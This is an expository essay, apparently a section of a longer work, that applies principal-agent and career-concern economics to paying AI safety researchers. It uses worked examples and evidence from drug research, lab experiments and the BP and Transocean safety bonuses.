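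The right bonus also depends on how a career is likely to end. *The Impact of the Likelihood of Turnover on Executive Compensation* distinguishes retirement from dismissal. An executive who may be fired for poor results already has a reason to work, so she needs less performance pay, while one who is about to retire needs more. The paper's estimates for a sample of chief executives were consistent with boards taking the likelihood of dismissal into account. If AI systems replaced all safety researchers at once, the effect on Ines would resemble retirement. If her employer kept the best researchers for longer, her reputation might decide whether she stayed, and she could have more reason to protect it.

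Learning by doing complicates the advice further. In both Camargo and colleagues' model and Gibbons and Murphy's, the best bonus in the last year of a career is the ordinary one-year bonus, but the models differ on how a longer career would change it. Uncertainty about an untested researcher's talent probably keeps her bonus below the one-year rate, so expecting a short career should raise it. For a mid-career researcher whose talent is better known, the value of building her skills may have pushed the bonus above that rate, and expecting a short career would then lower it. The case for more explicit pay is therefore strongest for new researchers.

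Larger bonuses might also tempt people with little time left in their jobs to neglect slow research. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, by Murphy and Gibbons, found that spending on research and development tended to be largest in chief executives' final years in office. This surprised Murphy and Gibbons. They had expected executives, who are often close to leaving, to cut research because that would immediately raise the accounting earnings on which their bonuses are based, while most of the harm would come after they left. The finding is somewhat reassuring, but an executive only approves the research budget, whereas a researcher with a year left decides whether to begin a two-year project.

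The advice to tie pay more explicitly to performance also assumes that the employer can measure performance. The employer has no good measure for the engineer who seals off a test machine. If she expects an AI system to have her job next year, the company would have to rely on its authority over her and her own wish to do the work properly.

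## What happens when capability work can be measured and safety work cannot?

So far Ines has had one task, and her employer could tie her pay to how well she did it. Now suppose she divides her week between making a model faster, which the company can measure, and searching it for dangerous behaviour, which the company can't. A bonus for speed has a drawback even if the measure is perfectly accurate, because it gives her a reason to search less. Economists call this the multitask problem.

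Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduced the problem of rewarding work that can only partly be measured in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and thought a fixed wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills well.

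### Why a flat salary can be best

The argument assumes that Ines will happily work up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, and needs extra pay only for hours beyond it. On a flat salary she doesn't care how she divides those 40 hours, so if her manager asks for 20 on each task, she agrees.

The company then adds a small commission for speed. An hour of either task tires her equally, but only work on speed earns the commission, so she spends all her time on speed. If an unchecked model is worthless to the company, the commission has made her whole week's work worthless. Even a one-cent commission would have this effect, whether or not she minded risk.

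Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to verify. A builder in a hurry would skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't write into a contract. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

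The conclusion is less extreme if the hours are not perfectly interchangeable. Say that Ines puts an effort of *a* into capability work and *b* into safety research, at a cost to her of *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *cab*. The number *c* shows how much more tiring each task becomes when she does more of the other. If she does some safety research for its own sake, the best bonus rate on capability work is

bonus = (f − cg)/(1 + rN(1 − c²))

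where f and g are the values to the employer of one more unit of capability and safety effort, N is the variance of luck in the capability measure, and r is how much she dislikes risk.

When *c* is zero, this is the ordinary trade-off between effort and risk. If f and g are both 1, *c* is 0.5 and she does not mind risk, the best rate is 0.5, half what it would be if capability work were her only task. With *c* still at 0.5, the best rate would be negative if safety effort were worth more than twice as much as capability effort.

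If work on one task makes the other easier, *c* is negative and the rate rises above 1. For example, building a training method might teach Ines where to look for its flaws. Better sales of safer models would not by themselves make *c* negative, because they make her safety research more valuable but no easier to do.

Some of the evidence comes from fast food. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. According to the multitask theory, a franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because she also owns the restaurant's long-term value and will protect it, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentive might let the restaurant deteriorate.

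This pattern fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations. The same is true of Anderson and Schmittlein's finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where an individual's sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves offer two explanations for that finding.

Ines's shares in her employer are too small a stake to motivate her the way ownership motivates a franchisee. But her reputation belongs to her, and if other people can judge her safety research, it gives her a reason to look after the part of her job that her bonus doesn't reward.

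### Adding a reputation for safety research

Kaarbøe and Olsen modelled this combination with hospitals in mind. A hospital can count the patients a doctor treats and pay her accordingly. It can't write a contract on the quality of her treatment, but other hospitals hear about that quality through professional networks, which affects the jobs they offer her.

Their model does not mention AI. Applying it here means treating capability work as the number of patients and safety research as the quality of care. The fit is imperfect, since much capability work is hard to measure and some safety research never reaches outsiders.

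In the model, Ines works for two years and doesn't mind risk. Her talent is equally useful in both tasks, and nobody knows it at the start. Employers see her results on each task and her overall contribution to the company, but the company can pay a bonus only on the capability result. Its best rate in the first year, if it wants her to do both tasks, is

bonus = f − (reputational incentive on capability) + c × (reputational incentive on safety − g)

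To set pay for capability work, the company starts from the full value of capability effort and subtracts the incentive that reputation already provides for it. The last term adjusts the pay to balance capability work against safety research. If reputation gives a researcher less reason to do safety research than the research is worth, the company should pay her less for capability work, so that she has less reason to neglect safety.

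The table varies the reputational incentive on safety research, with f and g set to 1, *c* to 0.5, and the reputational incentive on capability work to 0.2. The last column is the value of her effort to the company minus its cost to her.

| Reputational incentive on safety | Best bonus rate on capability | Capability effort | Safety effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
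| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

When the incentive on safety rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the best bonus on capability work also rises, from 0.60 to 0.75. If the company left the bonus at 0.60, Ines's safety effort would rise from 0.27 to 0.67 and her capability effort would fall from 0.67 to 0.47, which is a bigger shift than the company wants. Raising the bonus to 0.75 brings her capability effort back to 0.67 and still leaves her safety effort at 0.57, more than double what it was.

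Pay and reputation are therefore complements across the two tasks. Within one task they remain substitutes, as Gibbons and Murphy found.

A stronger reputational incentive for safety research is not always better for the company. With an incentive of 1, Ines puts 0.67 into each task, which is efficient. Above 1, she does more safety research than it is worth, and the net value falls. A researcher on a fashionable safety agenda might have an incentive this strong.

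### When the employer gives up on safety research

At the other end of the table, Ines does no safety research at all. To keep her working on both tasks, the company has to hold down the bonus on capability work and so forgo some of that work. This is worthwhile only if her reputation then produces enough safety research in return. The lowest incentive at which it does is

g − (g − cf)/√(1 − c²)

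which is 0.42 here. Just above that point, the best bonus is 0.51 and her safety effort is 0.09. Just below it, the company does better to raise the bonus to 0.80 and let her safety effort fall to zero. A slight drop in the attention that outsiders pay to safety research could therefore end it in a mixed job, although nobody had decided that it was worthless.

The calculation uses the value of safety research to the company. If much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people, the company will give up on safety research earlier than is best for the public. When the company values a unit of safety effort at 1.5, the point at which it gives up falls to 0.35.

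Safety research suffers more than capability work at the end of a career. In the model's second and last year, no reputational incentive remains, so the company pays a bonus rate of 1 on capability work and gets no safety research. The willing worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would still do some safety research in her last year if the company paid her a flat salary.

Bonuses can also be largest at the start of a career in this model, whereas they grow towards retirement in Gibbons and Murphy's. In the example, they would be largest at the start only if the reputational incentive on safety were above 1.4. The company would then pay large bonuses for capability work just to keep a young researcher from spending too much time impressing the safety community.

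Kaarbøe and Olsen also find that a noisier capability measure calls for a larger capability bonus, whereas the standard result is a smaller one. With more noise, employers rely more on Ines's safety results to judge her talent. This gives her more reason to do safety research for the sake of her reputation, so the company raises the capability bonus to restore the balance. If talent is worth 2 to employers and every variance is 1, doubling the noise in the capability measure raises the best bonus from 0.29 to 0.35. The result requires a worker who doesn't mind risk, since noise makes the bonus riskier and a risk-averse worker would want a smaller one.

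### When a good reputation lowers pay

In this model, a better reputation can lower Ines's future pay, although everything so far assumes that it raises it. Her second-year bonus pays 1 for each unit of capability output, and one more unit of talent produces one more unit of output. If rival employers would pay her 1.5 for that unit of talent, her employer must match them, so it adds 0.5 to her salary on top of the bonus. If rivals would pay only 0.8, her employer expects the bonus to overpay her by 0.2 and takes that amount off her salary.

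Extra effort this year makes her look more talented without making her so. When rivals pay 0.8, that effort would leave her with a lower salary next year and no greater ability to earn the bonus. Because good results lead to tougher terms, she has a reason to hold back, which economists call a ratchet effect. Her reputational incentives turn negative on both tasks, she does no safety research, and her employer has to pay a first-year bonus above 1 to get the capability work it wants.

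This happens when the market values a unit of talent less than a researcher's employer values a unit of capability effort, which seems unlikely if several AI developers want to hire her. It is more plausible that her reputational incentives would only weaken. Both are proportional to the gap between the two values, so if a unit of talent is worth 2 and the value of a unit of capability effort rises from 1 to 1.5, her reputational incentive for safety research halves. A boom in capability work could cause this, though it would probably also raise the value of talent.

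### Unclear missions

Outsiders can judge Ines's safety research only if they know she was trying to do some. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) studies this problem in government agencies, where officials often have several goals. It concludes that pursuing several missions weakens the reputational incentive, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) set out many of these ideas earlier.

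In his version, a result equals talent multiplied by effort, plus luck, so it reveals talent only to the extent that the worker tried. As an example, suppose talent has an average of 1, and talent and luck each have a variance of 1. If employers expect Ines to put a total effort of 1 into safety research alone, each extra unit of effort raises their estimate of her talent by 1/2. If they expect her to split the same effort evenly between two tasks, each extra unit raises it by only 1/3, because each of her two results contains as much luck as the single result did but only half the effort.

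An even split is also unstable. Both results count equally towards her reputation, so a slight preference for one task is enough to make her spend all her time on it. Employers will notice and stop paying attention to the other task.

Ines can then do a lot of safety research or none, depending on what employers expect of her. If they expect none, they will put a good safety result down to luck, so she has no reason to produce one and the neglect continues. If they do expect it, she may work hard. Suppose luck plays no part, her effort costs half its square and her discount factor is 0.9, as before. When employers expect an effort of *e*, they divide her result by *e* to estimate her talent, and she responds with an effort of 0.9/*e*. Her effort matches their expectation at 0.95.

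The political scientist James Wilson, whom Tirole quotes, found that agencies with a strong sense of mission gave little attention to anything outside it. Diplomats had little interest in embassy security, and intelligence officers worried too little about counterintelligence. A product team at an AI developer might well treat safety research the same way.

The problem is worse if outsiders can't tell what a researcher was aiming at. Much of the work on how models behave after their initial training could count as either safety or capability work. Someone who sees only a better-behaved model can't tell which part Ines worked on or what she was trying to achieve, so Ines gets partial credit or blame for the safety result. In the cases Tirole and Dewatripont worked out, she makes less effort than she would with one clear mission.

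A profession can help by defining good work. Tirole observes that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission stressed the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wanted to impress its own profession. Safety researchers who judge one another's work could similarly influence a colleague whose employer cares mainly about products.

### Separate safety teams or mixed jobs?

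If capability bonuses draw people away from safety research, a developer could assign the two kinds of work to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the hardest into another, even if the two workers are identical. It can then pay a strong bonus in the first job without affecting the second. At an AI developer, engineers might earn bonuses for capability work while a safety team is paid mainly by salary.

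They also find that two people should never be responsible for the same task. A bonus tied to a task's results exposes a person to luck, and sharing the task exposes two people to it. With a bonus rate of 0.5, a variance of 2 and a risk aversion of 0.5, the risk costs each person 0.125, so joint responsibility doubles the total to 0.25.

An employer can also forbid competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider employees who conduct private business during office hours, and show that the employer should ban the activity that takes too much of their attention, which may not be the least valuable one. By the same logic, a company might keep a safety researcher off capability projects even though she would do them well.

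Reputation is another reason to separate the jobs. Outsiders judge a specialist by fewer kinds of results, so each result counts for more. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that this strengthens her reputational incentive on the unmeasured task, and Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole likewise found that specialisation makes officials work harder. *Specialized Careers*, another theoretical paper, treats specialising as a way for a worker to commit to more effort, and finds that it may benefit society if switching fields is costly.

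Even so, separate jobs are often worse than mixed ones in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model. Their cost function makes the first units of effort on a task the least tiring, so two people who each do some of both tasks can achieve more than two specialists. The table compares the total net value of two workers when capability effort is worth 1 and *c* is 0.5.

| Value of safety effort | Reputational incentive on safety, mixed job | Reputational incentive on safety, specialist | Net value, mixed jobs | Net value, separate jobs |
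|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.38 |

Separate jobs do better than mixed jobs only in the last row, where safety research is worth more than capability work and outsiders barely notice it when it comes from someone with a mixed job. Separate jobs can also do better if the reputational incentive is far too strong, because then only one person does too much safety research instead of two. When both tasks are worth 1, the incentive has to be above about 1.8 for this to happen.

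In the first row, separate jobs produce a safety effort of 0.80 and mixed jobs only 0.53. The company prefers mixed jobs because they produce more capability work, but people who would bear the harm from an unsafe model might prefer separate jobs.

The advantage of mixed jobs also depends on the assumption that variety makes work less tiring. If a researcher has to concentrate on one hard problem for months to make progress, specialists could do better than they do in the table.

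A company may want to give workers several kinds of task at first to learn what they are good at. *Strategic Shirking* starts from the idea that firms should do this and let workers specialise later. It considers workers who deliberately do badly on tasks they dislike so that they can avoid those tasks in future. An engineer who wanted to stay in capability work could put little effort into a trial period on safety.

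A company may also have a selfish reason not to give employees work that reveals their talent. Bar-Isaac and Levy find that competition for workers motivates workers more but makes firms less willing to assign them such work. A developer might fear that if its safety team published its own results, rivals would learn whom to hire.

The theoretical case for a separate team is clearest for work that is easy to split off and hard to measure, such as interpretability research or the search for dangerous behaviour before a release. The team needs an audience that can judge its results, because reputation has to provide the incentive that a bonus can't. People who move to it from capability work may need a further incentive, because their talent is already well known and, in a model with a single kind of talent, their safety results would do little to change their reputations.

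Other safety work is part of capability work. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up tasks, since a worker can often trade care for speed within the same hour. While training a model, an engineer decides whether to investigate an odd result or ignore it. Setting up a separate safety team doesn't change that decision, and a large bonus for finishing quickly makes her more likely to ignore the result. If the company can't measure her care and outsiders never see it, the argument for paying her a flat salary still applies.

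## What do studies of research organisations find about pay and reputation?

Until the late 1970s, most drug companies paid their scientists largely fixed salaries because they could measure only part of the work, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise. A company could count the compounds that a research team patented, but it couldn't easily tell whether the team was also building up knowledge that would help it find drugs years later, because much of that knowledge existed only in the heads of experienced chemists.

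Then drug discovery became more like university biology. *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2004) traces the change to 1978, when Squibb announced the blood-pressure drug captopril. Squibb's researchers had found the drug by testing compounds against one biochemical mechanism in a glass dish, whereas earlier researchers might have injected the compounds into dogs. Scientists could publish the biology behind such work and have it judged by scientists elsewhere, so a manager who couldn't assess the science herself could now promote people according to their reputation outside the company.

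Some firms adopted this policy quickly. The most enthusiastic promoted researchers based on their publications and on letters from leading academics, much as a university department would. Others still ignored publications in promotion decisions well into the 1990s. Economists have used this difference to study what an employer gains by rewarding researchers for their reputation outside the firm.

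### Promotion for standing among outside scientists

*Measuring Competence?* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1994) used internal records from ten large drug companies to compare individual research programmes. Research productivity was higher at companies that promoted scientists based on their reputation outside the company. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) puts the productivity gap between the companies that did this least and most at about 40%.

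The firms chose their own promotion policies, so those policies may not have caused the whole gap. Henderson and Cockburn, in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, attribute a significant part of the productivity differences between drug firms to each firm's mix of research programmes. A firm with a fortunate mix would look productive whatever its promotion policy.

Stern adds that the firms that rewarded publication may have been more productive simply because their scientists were cheaper and better. He estimates that scientists accept salaries about 20% lower at a firm with strong incentives to publish. If salaries make up two-thirds of research spending, such a firm can hire about 15% more scientists for the same money, which would account for roughly 40% of the productivity gap. He calls this calculation preliminary. He also found signs that abler scientists were more likely to choose jobs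 that let them publish.

A company benefits from cheaper and better scientists as much as from harder-working ones. But after these corrections, much less of the 40% is evidence that the prospect of a reputation made anyone work harder.

### Did rewards for basic and applied research rise together?

Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a company that starts promoting scientists for basic research should either weaken or strengthen their incentive to produce patents, depending on why it made the change.

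Suppose that basic and applied research are each worth 1 to the company, and that more of one makes the other more tiring (*c* = 0.5, as in Ines's case). The scientist's risk aversion is 1. Luck adds a variance of 1 to the measure of applied research and 3 to the measure of basic research. The table shows the best incentive rates, and how they change if basic research becomes easier to measure or more valuable.

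| | Best rate on applied research | Best rate on basic research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Basic research is easier to measure (variance falls to 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Basic research is more valuable (worth 1.5) but no easier to measure | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The theory predicts that incentives on competing tasks are complements, so drug companies should have strengthened the incentives for both basic science and patents if they had become better at judging basic science. If they had only come to value basic science more, they should have weakened the incentive to produce patents, to give scientists more time for basic science.

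Cockburn and colleagues tested this prediction on nine drug companies between 1975 and 1990. After more than a hundred interviews with managers and scientists, they gave each firm a yearly score from 1 to 5 for how much a researcher's reputation outside the firm counted towards promotion. For applied research, they looked at the budgets of teams, which typically had four to seven scientists with PhDs. If a team produced more patents than expected, the company could give it more money the next year, which the team could spend on wages, staff or equipment within the firm's rules.

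The researchers predicted each team's patents from its past record and funding, then looked at how its budget changed when it did better or worse than predicted. Teams that beat the prediction received about $180,000 more than teams that fell short at firms that gave outside standing little weight, and over $350,000 more at firms that gave it a lot. These were substantial rewards, since the average programme spent $1.58 million a year.

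Cockburn and colleagues compared the same programmes before and after their firm began to give outside standing more weight. After the change, a year in which patents were one standard deviation above the prediction raised an average programme's budget by $390,000 more than it would have before. Because the comparison is within firms, the result cannot be explained by lasting differences in management style, such as some managers liking strong incentives of every sort.

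The evidence is weaker than the sample of 2,417 programme-years suggests, because promotion policy varied by firm, not by programme, and the within-firm comparison depends on only five policy changes. A bigger budget is also not necessarily a reward. An unexpected run of patents is evidence that a line of research is promising, which gives a company good reason to spend more on it even if nobody wants to reward the team. Cockburn and colleagues controlled for permanent differences between programmes and for trends in each area of medicine, but they could not rule out that the new science had changed both promotions and budgeting for reasons unrelated to incentives.

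*Balancing Incentives* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999), an earlier version of the study, found that budgets responded less to applied success at firms that made research budgeting decisions more centrally. The researchers took this as support for the idea, from Baker and colleagues' model, that an employer's own judgement can replace a verifiable measure. Presumably a central committee that examined the research itself had less need to count patents.

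Fieldwork by Cockburn and colleagues also bears on whether to separate safety research from capability work. Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise putting basic and applied research into separate jobs, as Hoffmann-La Roche did by founding the Roche Institute for fundamental biology. According to Cockburn and colleagues, such groups tended to become isolated, publishing many papers but contributing little to finding drugs. Most firms kept both kinds of research in the same small teams. A separate interpretability group could become similarly isolated if its members earned promotion by publishing and nobody who trained models used their results.

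### What scientists give up for the right to publish

Stern estimated the wage discount from a survey of biologists in 1998 and 1999, most of whom were finishing postdoctoral fellowships and looking for permanent research jobs. He compared offers made to the same person, using 166 job offers made to 66 biologists. Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those of scientists who may not would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom.

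Across all the job offers, salary was almost unrelated to permission to publish, but among offers to the same biologist, jobs that allowed publication paid about 25% less. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so a typical biologist gave up about $15,000 a year for permission to publish.

The biologists' rankings of their offers are consistent with this. Of the 53 who ranked them, only 16 put their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose projects. Jobs that let people continue their earlier research also tended to pay less, although much of that difference came from the type of employer.

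The 25% figure is uncertain because it depends on, at most, about a dozen jobs that did not allow publication. The salary analysis used 123 offers, and more than 90% of the offers allowed it. When Stern left out universities, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. The version published in 2004 still reports that non-academic offers with more scientific freedom tended to pay less.

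A biologist might accept less money in order to publish for two reasons. She might enjoy recognition from other scientists for its own sake, which Stern calls a taste for science, or she might be investing in her reputation. Stern tried to isolate the first motive by controlling for promotion opportunities and for how the biologists ranked each job's effect on their careers. These controls are crude, so the pay discount probably reflects both motives.

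The distinction matters for a researcher who expects AI systems to take over her job in two years. If she wants a reputation to help her career, she would give up less salary for it, because it would be worth little to her by then. But a short career gives her no reason to value publishing less if she simply likes seeing her name on a paper.

Sauermann and Roach later examined the same trade-off between publishing and pay in *The Price of Silence*. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), they asked doctoral students in science and engineering about it directly. Most preferred a job that allowed publication, but they differed widely in how much extra pay they would want for giving it up. An employer that forbids publication could therefore still hire the researchers who care least about it at little extra cost, but those researchers would also respond least to the prospect of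 a scientific reputation.

Sauermann and Cohen (2008), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, analysed survey data on more than 11,000 scientists and engineers in American industry and found that those who cared about intellectual challenge tended to be more innovative. Caring about pay was less strongly related to innovation. The link with intellectual challenge held even among people who worked similar hours, so motivation may affect how people work as well as how much. However, the survey recorded motives and performance at about the same time, so the link may arise partly because people who succeed at hard problems come to enjoy them more.

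### Long-term pay for heads of research

Long-term incentive pay has had some success in corporate laboratories. In the late 1980s, American companies began to tie their research heads' pay more closely to the company's economic results. Lerner and Wulf (2007), in *Innovation and Incentives*, compared this pay with the companies' patents. Among firms with a central research organisation, those that gave the head of research more long-term incentives, such as stock options and restricted shares, had patents that later patents cited more often, a rough sign that the inventions mattered. Short-term incentives, such as annual bonuses, had no clear relationship with innovation.

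This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. A board that expects its laboratory to do well may be more willing to offer options, and a research head who expects the same may be more willing to accept them. The finding also concerns the research head, who decides which projects the company funds and has far more influence on the company's value than Ines does. It is therefore weak evidence of whether shares would make Ines test a model more thoroughly.

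### Why it can pay to forgive early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) offers an explanation for why long-term incentives might work where annual bonuses do not. People who try a new method usually fail more often at first than people who improve a familiar one. A bonus for early success therefore encourages them to stick with what they know, even if the new method might turn out to be much better.

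Suppose Ines has two years to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models. The standard method has a 50% chance of finding something important each year. She could instead try a new method, which has a 40% chance of being good and a 60% chance of being bad. A good method would succeed 90% of the time, and a bad one 10% of the time. If the new method fails in the first year, she will go back to the standard one.

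The new method has only a 42% chance of success in the first year. If it succeeds, it is probably good, and it has a 79% chance of succeeding again. The researcher's chance of success in the second year is 62%, because she can drop the method if it fails in the first. The table shows how many bonuses she can expect under different rules.

| When Ines earns a bonus | Standard method | New method first |
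|---|---|---|
| For a success in either year | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| For a first-year success only | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| For a second-year success only | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| For a success in either year, but she loses her job if the first year fails | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The new method is better for the company because it produces 1.04 successes on average instead of 1.00. But an equal bonus each year gives Ines only a weak reason to try it, and the threat of dismissal removes that reason. Paying only for success in the second year gives her a much stronger reason.

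A late bonus could tempt her to do nothing in the first year. If she did nothing, she would start the second year with only the standard method and a 50% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 62% if she had tried the new one. The bonus therefore has to be large enough that a 12-point higher chance of earning it makes up for a year's effort.

Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success, and sometimes pays more after an early failure. In his example, an employee who tries the new method has a 29% chance of failing and then succeeding, compared with 25% for one who uses the standard method throughout. A success that follows a failure is therefore some evidence that the employee explored. Employees also have to believe that the company will keep its promise not to dismiss them, so job security and a long-term commitment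 on pay help to encourage exploration.

In Holmstrom's model, failure tends to damage a person's reputation most when it comes early in their career. If new researchers have the freshest ideas, concern about reputation discourages exploration by the people best placed to do it. A company could offset this by guaranteeing new researchers' jobs for several years.

### Tests of failure-tolerant rewards

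In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and prices. Each began with a strategy that had worked fairly well for a previous manager, but a better one existed at another location. Some participants received a fixed wage, some half of their profits from every round, and some half of their profits from the last ten rounds only.

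The people whose pay depended only on the last ten rounds explored the most and were the most likely to find the better strategy. Those paid a share of every round's profit tended to stay close to the strategy they had inherited. In further treatments, threatening to end the game early for poor results reduced exploration, and promising a payment if that happened partly restored it.

The experiment isolates the effect of pay because the researchers assigned the contracts at random, but it leaves out most of what matters in a research career. Participants could try a new location in a few minutes, whereas a new approach to AI safety could take years. No participant's reputation depended on lemonade sales, and profit was a perfect measure of success.

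*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of real scientists, had come to a similar conclusion. It compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation, gives scientists long-term support and freedom to change direction, and tolerates disappointing early results. Grants from the government's National Institutes of Health have shorter review cycles, specify in advance what the researcher should deliver, and are harder to renew after a project fails.

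The Hughes scientists were outstanding before the institute chose them, so the researchers compared them with other scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The researchers estimated that Hughes funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also produced more papers that hardly anyone cited, and they moved into new subjects more often. One would expect an increase in both highly cited and rarely cited papers from people who take greater risks.

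The institute may have seen promise that the scientists' records did not show, so even a careful comparison group cannot remove every difference. Its support also combines patience with generous funding and a prestigious title, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. The study also concerns research money, not personal pay. The scientists kept their university posts and continued to compete for reputation, which suggests that patient funding can work alongside career concerns.

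Manso co-wrote both of these tests of his own theory, so independent evidence is especially useful. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked American academics how the length and size of a hypothetical grant would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but made little difference to those without tenure, which fits Manso's emphasis on job security. The effects were small, however, and professors might act differently with a real grant.

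### From drug research to safety research

Drug research eventually produces a result that anyone can verify, a drug that works and sells, while safety research often does not. But drug companies could not base their scientists' pay on the final product either. According to Cockburn and colleagues, a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and only about 2% of promising leads reach the market. A drug's profits also depend on the people who run its clinical trials, manufacture it and sell it. So the companies had to rely on patents and publications, which came sooner but were only loosely related to the value of the research.

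The final product was still a useful check, because managers would eventually notice if a laboratory published widely and never contributed to a drug. Henderson and Cockburn could likewise compare promotion policies because each programme had a record of patents. Safety teams have no such record, because serious accidents are rare and the number of flaws a team finds depends on how many its company's models have. A developer could promote safety researchers on their publications for years without learning whether those publications had made its models safer.

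The history of the drug industry also suggests which kinds of safety work reputation can encourage. Much pre-release testing resembles drug research before 1978, when outsiders saw little of a scientist's long-term contribution. Interpretability research is closer to later drug discovery. If one person does both interpretability and capability work, the drug companies' experience offers some support for increasing the rewards for both together. It does not support giving large capability bonuses to someone whose other task is private testing.

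The drug companies' use of budgets as rewards could transfer more directly to AI developers. AI researchers need large amounts of computing power for experiments, and a developer could give more of it to a safety team that had done good work. This would reward the people who care most about the research, without the company having to measure each person's share of a joint result. Someone would still have to decide whether the work was good.

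Stern's study suggests that a developer could hire safety researchers for less if it let them publish. A developer that restricts publication might therefore have to pay more, and it would also lose the outside opinions that help it decide whom to promote. The size of the discount would probably differ from what Stern found, because he studied a small group of biologists in the late 1990s.

Pay that tolerates failure suits researchers who are looking for new methods, because someone who spends two years on an unfashionable safety agenda and finds that it doesn't work has still told her colleagues something useful. Such pay does not suit an engineer who seals off a test machine, because she already knows how to do the job, and if she does it badly, the model may reach the internet. A developer that promised to tolerate failure would therefore need to say which work the promise covered, and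 to exclude containment and the standard checks before a release.

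## What happens when pay is tied to safety?

Oil, software and aircraft companies have all tied pay to safety, usually soon after a serious failure. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean-owned rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the worst oil spill in American history. Both companies already based part of people's pay on safety.

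### BP and Transocean

That October, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff that their bonuses for the last quarter of the year would depend on safety alone. According to *BP to base bonuses on safety* (Censky, 2010), BP normally used a mix of operational, financial and safety goals, and it kept that mix for the first three quarters. *New BP boss says staff bonuses linked to safety* (Capital FM, 2010) quotes the sole criterion as "performance in safety, compliance, silent running and operational risk management", together with behaviour that supported those goals. The new rule applied to BP's operating businesses, and BP would judge each one by its progress.

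For three months, BP tied the whole bonus to safety. Nobody can say what this achieved, because blowouts are years apart and a quarter without one is weak evidence that the bonus worked. According to Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011), Dudley also set up a safety division with broad powers, and BP's two most senior exploration and production executives left. Any improvement could have come from those changes or from regulators' attention. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that a BP spokesman denied the bonus was a publicity stunt and said it was meant to strengthen the safety culture quickly. The article adds that Shell had linked staff bonuses to safety for years.

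Fortune's reporter also saw a sign at BP's London headquarters counting "safe days worked" in the building. It read 1,167 on 3 November 2010, six months after the explosion.

The BP board's pay committee used its judgement to set directors' 2010 bonuses. It decided that the spill "overrode the normal metrics for bonus outcomes", SBS reported. Dudley gave up his bonus and the finance director got 30% of his, or $207,000, according to City AM's *BP cancels its bonuses after Gulf disaster*.

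Transocean used a formula to tie executive bonuses to safety. The formula became public in unusual detail because the company had described 2010 as its best year ever for safety, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked it to explain. Transocean (2011) replied that safety determined a quarter of each executive's target bonus. Half of that quarter depended on the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses, including deaths, per 200,000 hours worked. The other half depended on how bad each incident could have been, on a scale from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

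The injury rate for 2010 was 0.74, just missing the target of 0.73. The severity score was 35.4, better than the target of 38. By the formula, the executives had earned 115% of their target for safety.

The injury rate includes deaths, although Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, complained that these statistics ignored the deaths. But the rate gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.74 means 148 recordable cases, and the nine Transocean employees who died would be nine of them. Over the same hours, eleven separate scores of 30 would add only 1.65 to the severity measure. Local managers assigned the severity scores for incidents on their own rigs, although the company reviewed them.

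A low injury rate is weak evidence that the risk of a blowout is low. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, a panel chaired by James Baker told BP in 2007 that it had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe.

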